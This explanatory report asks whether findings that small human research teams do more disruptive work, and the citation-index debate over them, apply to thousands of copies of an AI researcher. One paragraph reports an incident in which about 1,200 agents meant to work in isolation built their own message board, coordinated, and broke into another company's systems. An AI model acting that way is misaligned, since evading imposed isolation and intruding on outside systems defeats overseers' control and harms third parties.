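# Which explanations for small-team disruption would apply to copies of an AI researcher

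## The question, and what copies of an AI researcher are

Leading AI companies are trying to build AI models that can do AI research on their own. A company that succeeds will be able to run many copies of the same model at once. If a laboratory runs 10,000 copies of a capable AI researcher, does it have one huge, cautious team or thousands of small, bold ones?

The question comes from a study of human teams, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. It reported that small teams more often produce disruptive work, which later researchers cite instead of what came before it. Large teams more often produce developmental work, which later researchers cite together with its predecessors because it extends them. Huang and Xie dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are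 more, not less, disruptive* (2026), where they attribute it to a flaw in the citation measure. But suppose the finding holds. The usual explanations for it involve careers, group pressure, meetings, bosses and conversation, and it is not obvious that any of these has a counterpart among copies of a program.

### Copies as headcount

Forecasters of automated AI research mostly count copies as extra researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, for example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. They divide this by 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens for one researcher's working day, which is the average output of models in a test of AI research tasks on runs of up to eight hours. The result is about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million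 once they allow for a factor of ten either way. They assume that a model as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. On the central figure, the work of 10,000 researchers would use one two-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity.

Chan and colleagues adapted the method from the research group Epoch AI, whose *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts the number at about 7 million, counting only work on tasks that AI can already do. On the human side of the comparison, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought guesses in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI number only in the "double digits".

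A headcount doesn't measure how good the researchers are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that in the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and that seems right.

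A headcount also leaves out how the researchers are organized, which forecasters have paid much less attention to. Some forecasters do discount added copies. Tadepalli raises total research effort to a power λ of at most 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working in parallel repeat one another's work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a similar exponent for added labor. But these exponents apply to a total, so the formula gives the same result for ten thousand copies in one team as for ten thousand copies in a thousand teams. The economist Phil Trammell comes closer to addressing organization in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), which considers how many researchers can usefully work at once. That paper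 is about the speed of research, though, and not whether it breaks new ground.

James Evans, who co-wrote the small-team study, has pointed to the same gap. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) note that social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and similar factors affect a group's performance, and that almost nobody has applied the results to AI reasoning.

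In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which thousands of agents worked in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code, instead of only answering questions. Whoever sets up such a project has to decide which agents exchange messages and which work alone, and so picks a team size, knowingly or not.

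### Weights, contexts, copies and teams

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model does well on its training data and tasks. The weights hold what the model has learned and stay fixed after training. A *copy*, or instance, is one running session of the model. All copies of a model have the same weights, but each has its own *context*, the text and other data it is processing: its instructions, the papers and code it has opened, the results of its experiments and its notes. Other copies do not have this material unless a person or program passes it to them.

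An AI researcher here is a copy with a research task in its context and tools to carry it out. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents an example, The AI Scientist, which creates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyzes the data, writes up the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a major machine-learning conference's workshop, which had a 70% acceptance rate. In machine learning, AI is still some way from being the *capable* researcher in the opening question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could come up with a training method as good as one that humans had just invented and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

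It is tempting to picture copies as very similar colleagues, but they differ from colleagues in ways that bear on the small-team question.

Copies of an AI researcher have all had exactly the same training. Two human researchers in one field have read different things, had different teachers and pursued different ideas that failed. Two copies can act differently only because of their contexts and some randomness in how models generate text. A developer could train some copies further for a specialty, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagines in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but these variants would have new weights and would no longer be copies in the strict sense.

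They are also easy to duplicate. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained a model can then run many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the leading models of the time could probably run as hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and expected many millions within a few years. A new copy can begin with the weights and even the whole context of an existing one, as Trammell notes, while a new human colleague needs years of study and then months to settle in. Evans and colleagues describe agents that already copy themselves to handle complex tasks. An agent starts new copies, gives each a part of the task, and recombines the results.

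A copy has no career, so it earns no salary, has no promotion to wait for and, in Trammell's example, will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a rival company. It also doesn't have a past in the way a colleague does. It can use only its weights, its context and any files it can look up. When the session ends, it loses anything that wasn't saved, which can include lessons from a failed project.

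In this report, an *AI team* is a set of copies that exchange messages or follow one plan that divides a task among them. Copies that do neither count as separate teams, even if they run in the same building and received the same instructions. So 10,000 copies can be one team of 10,000, a thousand teams of ten, or 10,000 teams of one, and the laboratory can switch between these arrangements by changing which copies may message each other. Amodei likewise describes future AI as millions of copies that can act independently on unrelated tasks or work together as humans would.

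Agents assigned to work separately may not stay separate. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents improvised a message board, coordinated over it, and went on to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had started as roughly 1,200 teams of one but came to work much more like a single team.

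### Small teams and independent teams

The phrase "many small teams" combines two conditions. Each team is small, and the teams are independent, meaning that knowing what one team tries is little help in predicting what the next will try. With human researchers, the two conditions usually occur together. Small groups at different universities have different members with different training, so they are fairly independent without anyone arranging it.

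Splitting copies into more teams does not by itself add variety. Suppose the laboratory splits its 10,000 copies into 1,000 teams of ten, and each team has a 1% chance of finding a disruptive idea within a year. If the teams are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99%, and the laboratory can expect about ten successes. If all the teams think exactly alike, there is a 1% chance that every team finds the same idea and a 99% chance that none of them finds anything. The average number of successes is still ten, and each team is as small as before, but the laboratory has in effect one team's worth of variety.

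Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Shared weights bring them closer to the second, since copies tend to have similar ideas and blind spots. Trammell illustrates the drawback with an example from physics, where one Einstein working alongside one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have. The copies' contexts can make them even more alike if the laboratory sends every team the same instructions and reading list.

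Researchers can also lose independence by sharing channels of communication. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 research agents for twelve weeks. The laboratories operated separately, each with its own hardware, budget and research topics. But about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and all the agents had access to one preprint server and one chat workspace, where they exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 rooms they had created. Human scientists normally depend on one another in this way to some extent, since they read the same journals, but these agents also had common training. By the definition above, agents that wrote to one another across laboratories belonged to one AI team, regardless of which laboratory paid for them.

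Whether small size alone helps an AI team depends on why it helps human teams. A laboratory could limit every team to three copies and still lack what makes a large group of small human teams productive.

### Five mechanisms and a test for each

Researchers have proposed several reasons why large human teams might do less disruptive work.

- Risk and careers: a large team needs a steady stream of funding and success to pay its people, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be more sensitive to the loss of reputation and support that follows a failure.
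- Consensus pressure: members of a group move towards what the others have said, so an odd proposal may die before anybody has tried it.
- Coordination cost: the more members a team has, the more time, messages and errors go into dividing the work and joining it up again, which favors projects whose parts are clear from the start.
- Hierarchy: large teams tend to have a few leaders and many people who carry out the leaders' plans, so fewer heads contribute to the direction of the work.
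- Tacit exchange: researchers in close contact pass on half-formed ideas and know-how that they could not fully put into words, and members of a large or scattered team do less of this.

Whether one of these mechanisms applies to copies depends on what produces it in people, whether copies have that cause too, and whether the mechanism's effect grows with the size of the AI team. If copies have the cause and the effect does grow, the mechanism *carries over*. If they lack the cause and nothing replaces it, the mechanism *drops out*. If they lack the human cause but training or instructions bring about something similar, the mechanism *returns in another form*.

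Caution about failure shows how the test works. People are cautious partly because they have jobs to lose. Copies have no jobs to lose, but they might still be cautious because of how they were trained. A developer might reward a model in training for completing tasks and never for an ambitious failure, and the model might learn to prefer safe projects.

Caution in the weights would still not reproduce the small-team pattern, because it is just as strong in a copy working alone as in a member of a team of a thousand. AI teams of every size would be timid, and splitting them up would not help. But caution would grow with team size if the copies were instructed that every member must approve a project before the team uses computing time on it. Three copies may well all agree to something strange, whereas in a team of a thousand at least one is likely to object. The laboratory could remove this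 kind of caution by deleting that instruction.

If a mechanism produces the small-team effect by making large teams cautious, and it doesn't apply to copies, then large teams of copies should act more like small ones. Its absence wouldn't make small teams of copies less bold than small human teams. For example, suppose the effect among people came entirely from fear for funding and reputation, and copies have no careers to protect. Fifty copies in one team should then be about as willing as three to try something that will probably fail, and the laboratory could keep its 10,000 copies in a single team without making them more timid.

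The reasoning is reversed for a mechanism that gives small teams an advantage. Tacit exchange may be one. If a few people in one room do better work because they learn things from each other that nobody writes down, and copies can pass on only what they write, then a team of ten copies would lack an advantage that a team of ten people has. The difference between large and small teams would also shrink in that case, but because the small teams had become worse.

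## Do small teams do more disruptive work? The 2019 study and its critics

The evidence that small teams do more disruptive work rests largely on one number, the *disruption index*. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it in 2017 to separate patents that displace earlier technology from patents that consolidate it. Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to papers and software as well as patents in their 2019 study, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Most of the debate since then has been about the properties of the index.

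### The disruption index

The index sorts later papers into three groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper scores 1 if later researchers cited it but none of its references, and −1 if they always cited it together with its references. The table compares an invented paper's score with the score it might have had if its reference list were longer.

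| | Short reference list | Longer reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only the paper (F) | 45 | 35 |
| Cite the paper and its references (B) | 15 | 25 |
| Cite only its references (R) | 40 | 140 |
| Disruption index (D) | 30/100 = 0.30 | 10/200 = 0.05 |

The paper has the same contents and 60 citations in both columns, but the longer reference list lowers its score in two ways. The first is dilution. Other papers cite the added references, so R grows, which alone would lower the score to 30/200 = 0.15. The second is reclassification. Ten later papers that seemed to cite only this paper also cite one of the added references, so they move from F to B. Dilution pulls every score towards zero, including negative ones, so it can make a disruptive paper look neutral, but only reclassification can make it look developmental.

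Real scores are very close together. According to *The golden cage of science* (2026), about 30% of articles score between −0.001 and 0.001. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly reported percentile ranks among all papers, which can make tiny differences look large. In their data, review articles averaged −0.0009 (the 46th percentile), while the original research they reviewed averaged 0.0008 (the 77th percentile). That gap of 31 percentile points is a difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1.

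### What Wu, Wang and Evans found

Wu and colleagues analyzed 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million US patents, and 16 million software projects on GitHub. For the software projects, they counted copying somebody's code to build on it as a citation. To check the index, they asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The papers named as disruptive averaged 0.21, and those named as developmental averaged −0.01.

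They also gave two examples with similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper that introduced self-organized criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles drift into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche, scored 0.86. A 1995 paper that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted in the 1920s, scored −0.58. That work still earned a share of a Nobel Prize, so developmental papers can also be great.

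In all three datasets, disruption fell with each added team member. 8.6% of single-author papers were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%. Ten-author papers did better on citations and were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited 5%.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work. About 7.2% of solo papers were among the 5% of papers that cited the oldest work, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers. Small teams' papers took longer to attract attention, if they ever did.

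In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concluded from the study that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many smaller and "largely disconnected" efforts. But the study measured only the size of teams, not how independent they were.

Two details matter more for copies of an AI model than they do for human science policy.

Disruption fell as teams grew even when Wu and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers, a method called *author fixed effects*. They used it to test whether small teams might be more disruptive simply because bold people prefer them, and concluded that most of the effect comes from people working differently in teams of different sizes. An effect due only to who joins small teams would not apply to copies of an AI researcher, because every team would contain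 the same model. The nearest human equivalent is a researcher who publishes in both small and large teams. The comparison is imperfect because people may take different projects to different teams, and the main controls for topic were only ten broad fields.

The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but not consistently in engineering or in computer science, where most AI research is done. Wu and colleagues note that researchers in these two fields publish mainly in conference proceedings, while their database covered only journals. The exception may therefore reflect a gap in the data or a real difference between fields, but either way the study's results for papers are poor evidence about teams of AI researchers. Its software result is more relevant, but it is weaker than the sample of 16 million projects suggests, because only 26,900 of them were in the citation network analyzed, and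 69% of those had the maximum disruption score of 1.

### Controls, citation windows and the size of the effect

Reference lists and teams have both grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The average team in Wu and colleagues' data grew from 2 authors in 1954 to 5.5 in 2014. Longer reference lists lower the disruption index, so anything else that grew over those decades will tend to correlate with lower scores, even if it has no effect on how disruptive research is. Wu and colleagues' regressions controlled for year, field and author, but not for the number of references or citations.

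Petersen and colleagues isolated the effect of reference list length by comparing two formats of article in the journal *PNAS*. From 2011 the journal published some articles in a longer, online-only format, which it reviewed in the same way as the others. These articles had 57 references on average, compared with 41, but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. However, the test used only the size of each score, not its sign, so although it is good evidence of dilution, it does not show that long lists make papers look developmental.

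Petersen and colleagues then examined 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for references and citations. Disruption now rose with team size, but only weakly. Teams of 2 and 25 differed by 0.09 standard deviations, a difference Petersen and colleagues describe as at the level of noise.

Lingfei Wu, the lead author of the 2019 study, replied with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from a paper's first five years, which could be unfair to small teams if their work takes longer to be noticed. Lin, Li and Wu first reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window. With the same controls, the effect turned negative once the window reached about ten years. They also saw it reverse when they scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 over both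 five and twenty years, so the change was not due to comparing older papers with newer ones.

By this point, whether small teams appeared more or less disruptive depended on choices that reasonable researchers make differently. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) ran every combination of the disputed choices on one dataset. They used five versions of the index, four citation windows, and models with and without controls for citations, references, outliers and authors, for a total of 320 models. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 models and significantly more disruptive in 38, with no significant difference in 60.

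They then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, keeping only those that compared authors with themselves, controlled for citation counts and used a window of at least ten years. Of the 60 models left, 58 showed a significant negative effect of team size and none showed a significant positive one. Half of the 60 also controlled for the number of references, and at least 28 of those 30 must have shown a significant negative effect. This is evidence against explaining the small-team effect entirely by reference lists.

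But the effect was tiny. On average, each added member lowered the score by 0.0091 standard deviations, so teams of 2 and 7 differed by about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile of disruptiveness was about six times as large, at 30%. In this sample, 5% of a standard deviation is roughly 0.0006 on the index itself, which is too little to mean much. It would still move a paper about nine percentile points in the middle of the distribution, where scores are close together, if they are spread as *The golden cage of science* describes. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that for practical purposes small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developmental work.

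Their results also weaken the explanation based on citation windows. Longer windows moved their estimates very slightly in favor of large teams, the opposite of what Lin, Li and Wu had found. Comparing papers by the same author did the most to make the effect negative. But their sample was small and unusual. To avoid errors from missing references, they kept about 108,000 papers from 2000 to 2005 out of more than 8 million, and about 80% of those they kept were in biology or medicine.

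A laboratory hoping for breakthroughs also needs to know how often teams produce extreme successes. Small teams could produce many more of these than large teams while having nearly the same average score. Wu and colleagues' figures of 8.6% and 1.4% do measure the extremes, but they are especially vulnerable to bad data. An item with hardly any recorded references can easily get a very high score, and such items are often editorials or comments. Later researchers excluded papers with fewer than five or ten references for this reason, whereas Wu and colleagues report no such minimum. The true gap in extreme successes may therefore be much smaller than sixfold.

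### Huang and Xie's reversal

In October 2026, Huang and Xie went further than earlier critics and argued that large teams are the more disruptive ones. They analyzed 47 million publications with at least five references each. The average disruption index fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 items, and stayed near zero beyond that. To see how much of this fall was mechanical, they scrambled the citation network, changing which papers cited which but keeping each paper's number of references and citations nearly the same. About 85% of the fall remained, although the scrambled network contained no information about disruption. Dilution caused this remaining fall, since hardly any later paper in that network cites a paper together with its references.

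Next they tried to make teams of all sizes comparable through *reference balancing*. They randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until the reference lists for every team size had the same distribution of lengths as those of solo papers. When they recalculated the index, disruption rose with team size for every citation window from two to thirty years.

The procedure favors large teams for reasons unrelated to their research. When it deletes 15 of a ten-author paper's 30 references, a later paper that cites the ten-author paper and one of the deleted references now counts as citing the ten-author paper alone, so it moves from B to F. A solo paper that started with 15 references loses none, so its score doesn't rise. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises scores, so they compare only the slope across team sizes. But the slope depends on how much each group's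 scores rose, and only the multi-author papers had references deleted. They call the exercise a diagnosis and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

Their supplement also shows that larger teams have not always cited more. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, solo papers had longer reference lists on average than papers of any other team size. The argument may still hold, because with all years pooled, single authors write a larger share of the papers with short lists, where the index is most sensitive.

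It is also unclear whether researchers should correct for the length of reference lists at all. If large teams cite more because each member adds a few favorite papers, or their own, then list length is a *confounder*, something that distorts the comparison, and researchers should correct for it. Wu and colleagues' data offer some support for this explanation. Self-citations made up 2.9% of citations to solo papers and around 30% of citations to papers by teams of 50 or more, although the small-team effect remained when they removed self-citations.

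But small teams may have short reference lists because they work on ideas with few predecessors. If so, the short list is part of how they disrupt, and correcting for it removes some of the effect being measured. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output and influence, which cited six works and started a line of research. They could not decide which account is right, so they ran their models with and without the correction. Both accounts are probably partly true, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

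### The one-reference index and the prize test

Huang and Xie's main evidence comes from a new measure, the *one-reference index*. It calculates D for a paper using one of its references at a time, then averages the results, so a long reference list no longer produces a large R. By this measure, disruption rises with team size, from an average of 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. (A caption in their supplement gives the rise as 0.019, less than a third as much, without explaining the difference.) The rise appears in all four broad domains they studied, none of which is computer science by itself.

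To show that the one-reference index is better than the disruption index, they tested both on six sets of celebrated papers, including work that won the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award in computer science and the Lasker Awards in medicine. The score is how often an index ranks a randomly chosen celebrated paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random ranking would score 0.5. The one-reference index scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on all six sets. The disruption index ranged from 0.79 for the Turing Award down to 0.26 for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. For papers that later won "test of time" awards at computer science conferences, it scored 0.55, little better than chance.

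Prizes often go to important work whether or not it is disruptive, as the Bose–Einstein paper shows, so these results are weaker evidence for the index than they seem. An index could also do well on this test simply by detecting highly cited papers.

The one-reference index does seem to depend heavily on citation counts. Suppose 500 papers cite a certain reference but not the paper being scored. A paper with 1,000 citations, 50 of them from papers that also cite the reference, scores (950 − 50) / (950 + 50 + 500) = 0.6. A paper with 10 citations, none of them from papers that also cite the reference, scores 10/510, or about 0.02. The less-cited paper gets about one-thirtieth of the score, even though it has broken with its predecessor more completely.

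The original index also gives little-cited papers scores near zero, but it can place a famous paper at either extreme. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, show why famous papers seldom reach the negative extreme with the new index. A paper's score against one reference is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite that reference. The reference must therefore have more than half as many citations as the focal paper. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer, so the scores against them are positive whatever the paper contributed, and these scores dominate the average.

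The Bose–Einstein paper, for example, scored −0.59 against its most important predecessor, which had produced the first such condensate earlier the same year, but close to +1 against some little-cited papers on magnetic and optical traps. In this dataset, it scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the one-reference index. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of these had positive scores on the one-reference index. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to heavily cited references, which might reduce the problem, but they report their results for the unweighted version.

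Lin and colleagues also reran the Nobel test using the disruption index without its sign, so that −0.5 and 0.5 count the same. Its result improved from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the one-reference index. We can't use this test to determine which index measures disruption, because the old index does better on it when the distinction between disruptive and developmental work is removed.

Larger teams receive more citations, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 may partly or wholly reflect their papers' popularity. Huang and Xie could have addressed much of this problem by checking whether citation count alone identifies prize papers, and whether large teams still look more disruptive than small teams when their papers have equally many citations. In their supplement, they run the first check on reference count, which predicts prizes poorly, but they run neither check on the number of citations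 a paper receives.

The defenders' new evidence is also incomplete. Lin and colleagues compared papers with exactly the same number of references (20, 30 or 40), which is a fairer method than deleting references. Multi-author papers were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%, especially when they had ten or more authors. But Lin and colleagues don't report results for the most disruptive papers. Large teams may be overrepresented there too, because widely cited papers are less affected by dilution. The result supports the claim in their title, that large teams develop science, but doesn't show whether small teams disrupt it more.

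*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes a separate debate, involving the same index, about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. That debate was still not fully resolved in October, according to *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026). The models that compare authors with themselves over long periods seem the most trustworthy, and they suggest that small teams have a real but very small advantage on average. Huang and Xie give good reasons to distrust the large differences reported in 2019, but much weaker reasons to believe that larger teams are more disruptive.

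### Why a small total effect can hide large mechanisms

Pressure to agree, the effort of coordinating and the other proposed mechanisms could be real even if team size had a weak or reversed effect on disruption, because larger teams also have advantages and citation data show only the net effect. Huang and Xie mention that larger teams can cover more specialized knowledge, combine ideas in new ways and draw on more varied backgrounds.

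Suppose that when a human team grows from three members to thirty, pressure to agree halves the chance that it will pursue a strange idea, while wider knowledge doubles the chance that someone has one worth pursuing. Large and small teams would then be equally disruptive, and a study of their papers would find no difference. Adding copies of one model would widen a team's knowledge much less. If pressure to agree affected the copies as it does people, a large AI team would be less disruptive than a small one, even though human teams showed no difference. If it didn't affect them, the large AI team would avoid the pressure to agree but still lack most of the benefit of wider knowledge.

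The overall result for human teams, whatever it turns out to be, therefore can't simply be applied to copies. Each mechanism needs its own evidence. Some of it comes from comparing teams of equal size, such as small teams with and without government grants, or teams with one leader and teams with many. Wu and colleagues also cite experiments and field studies in which people in larger groups came up with fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned, and more often rejected outside views. These findings don't depend on the disruption index, so its flaws don't affect them.

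## Risk, careers and credit: what grant terms do to researchers

The members of a large human team need salaries, its junior scientists need publications before they apply for their next job, and its leader has to persuade funders again every few years. Wu and colleagues had these pressures in mind when they suggested that large teams are more sensitive to failure. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation from a sociological perspective, told The Conversation that a small team can take risks more easily because less money and fewer careers depend on the result.

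This may well be true of a collaboration with hundreds of members. But Walsh also noted that the small-team effect appears between one and ten members, and a team of six doesn't have a much larger payroll to protect than a team of four. It isn't even obvious that failure is more dangerous for larger teams. Wang, Yan and Cui (2023), in *Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination*, argue that large teams can draw on more resources and so cope better with risk, while failure does more damage to small ones.

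### Small teams with government grants

If money makes teams cautious, small teams that depend on grants should be cautious too. Wu and colleagues checked this with 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged one of five large public funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Small teams in this group were as developmental as large ones. The funded papers' average disruption score was −0.0024, around the 31st percentile of all papers from those years. Disruptive work by teams of three or fewer was about half as common among papers funded by the US National Science Foundation as among papers from the same journals with no recorded funding. It was nearly three times as common among papers that won a Nobel Prize as in a similar comparison group.

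Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals. Applicants may expect this and write safe proposals. Or a small team may start with an open mind but then feel bound to carry out the plan it was paid for, even when something more interesting turns up.

The comparison is rough. The database began recording funding only in 2008, so many of the "unfunded" papers from earlier years probably had grants. The comparison also relies on the disruption index, so longer reference lists in funded papers could explain some of the gap. Still, all three reasons concern the terms of a team's funding, and none requires a big team or a salary. A copy of an AI model can face a cautious reviewer, write what the reviewer wants to read, or keep to an approved plan after it has stopped making sense.

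### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi spent nearly all the grant on that project anyway. It worked within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it, but his funding would have ended if the project had not produced good data in time.

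Capecchi ignored the incentives, but *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied what scientists do when the incentives change. The standard NIH grant in the study typically lasted three years, paid for a specific project, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, instead appointed people, usually for five years, and let them change projects as they liked. The first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review received two more years of money to wind down or find another funder. According to an economic model by Manso, the best way to encourage people to explore is to let them fail early without punishment and reward them for success in the long run, which is roughly what the institute's terms did.

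Scientists who win a Howard Hughes appointment are already exceptional, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, rather than with ordinary grantees. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. The researchers estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from their record, including highly cited papers and earlier NIH funding. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 appointees and 348 prizewinners. In their preferred analysis, they gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees and compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

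The appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Because highly cited papers increased by more than the total, they made up a larger share of the appointees' output.

Appointees also had about a third more flops than comparable prizewinners, along with 35% to 43% more hits. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it did worse, relative to other papers of its year, than everything the scientist had published before the appointment date, and as a hit if it did better than everything before. This is what one would expect if appointees were taking bigger risks, and it is hard to explain by talent alone, since more talented people should flop less.

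Their research topics changed as well. The keywords on their papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work and tended to be newer to biology. A wider range of journals cited their papers. When they did apply to the NIH, its reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than the prizewinners' proposals.

The two groups published similar numbers of papers for about three years, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged the appointees on a three-year cycle would have seen no benefit.

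Some doubt remains about the cause. The Institute's appointees had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Its selection panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. In addition, the study measured citations, and a highly cited paper can develop existing ideas rather than disrupt them. But the evidence for greater risk-taking is good, because it includes failures and changes of topic as well as successes.

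Howard Hughes investigators typically led groups of 10 to 25 people and had salaries to pay, yet their groups became more adventurous when their funder stopped punishing early failure. At least in human groups of this size, caution seems to depend a good deal on funding terms.

### The odds on a risky project

Most scientists have no such protection, and Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to determine whether taking risks benefits them. Both this version and the one published in 2015 in the *American Sociological Review* cover biomedical chemistry. Foster and his colleagues treated two chemicals as linked when the same article dealt with both, and sorted the links that scientists published between 1983 and 2008. About 86% repeated a known link. Another 12% connected two known chemicals for the first time, and fewer than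 2% involved a chemical that was new to the literature.

These proportions hardly changed over 25 years, even though the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Many of the unexplored links were surely worthless, but it would be odd if the share worth trying had fallen at just the rate needed to keep scientists' habits constant.

Risky papers earned more citations. An article that only repeated known links received 8.4 citations on average, one with a new link 11.0, and one with a new chemical 12.9. But a failed attempt may produce no article at all. To match a conservative project's average citations, a project on a new link would need to succeed at least 76% as often, and one on a new chemical at least 65% as often. For example, if a conservative project leads to a paper 80% of the time, it earns 0.8 × 8.4, or about 6.7 citations on average, and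 a project on a new chemical would have to succeed at least 52% of the time to match it.

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects do this well. They could not observe failed projects, so this is a judgment, but it seems reasonable. If they are right, a scientist who wants only citations should nearly always choose safe projects.

Some scientists pursue risky research anyway, and Foster and colleagues think the most plausible reason is the hope of a major discovery and the recognition it brings. The winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other authors. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) reports that prizewinners in many fields were more innovative than matched scientists even before they won. This finding fits the explanation, but it would also hold if prize committees reward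 people who would have been bold even without the hope of recognition.

Scientists have two separate reasons to avoid risky projects. First, a risky project may bring less reward on average. Second, a scientist has only a few years to succeed and cannot average the result over thousands of attempts. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans proposed two ways around the second problem. Institutions could reward whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or fund individuals and let them spread risk across their projects.

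A laboratory with 10,000 copies can easily tolerate failed projects, because no copy needs to earn a living. It may accept 9,900 failures if the other hundred projects are good enough. But low average payoff will remain an obstacle to risky projects if the laboratory judges copies by a measure such as citations per project.

### How credit spreads researchers out

Career incentives make researchers play safe, but they can also lead some to work on approaches that look unlikely to succeed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued this in 1990, and Michael Strevens developed the argument in 2003, with particular attention to the rule that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first.

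Suppose there are two ways to attack a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of working and approach B has a 20% chance, as long as somebody tries them. There are 100 researchers, and if an approach works, everyone who worked on it gets an equal share of one unit of credit. With *n* researchers on A, each of them can expect 0.6/*n*, and each researcher on B can expect 0.2/(100 − *n*). People will move to whichever approach offers more until the two are equal:

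0.6 / *n* = 0.2 / (100 − *n*), so *n* = 75

Seventy-five researchers end up on A and 25 on B, and each expects 0.008 units. Nobody has to plan this split. The 25 choose B because A is crowded, and none of them has to believe B is the better approach. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%, compared with 60% if everyone works on A.

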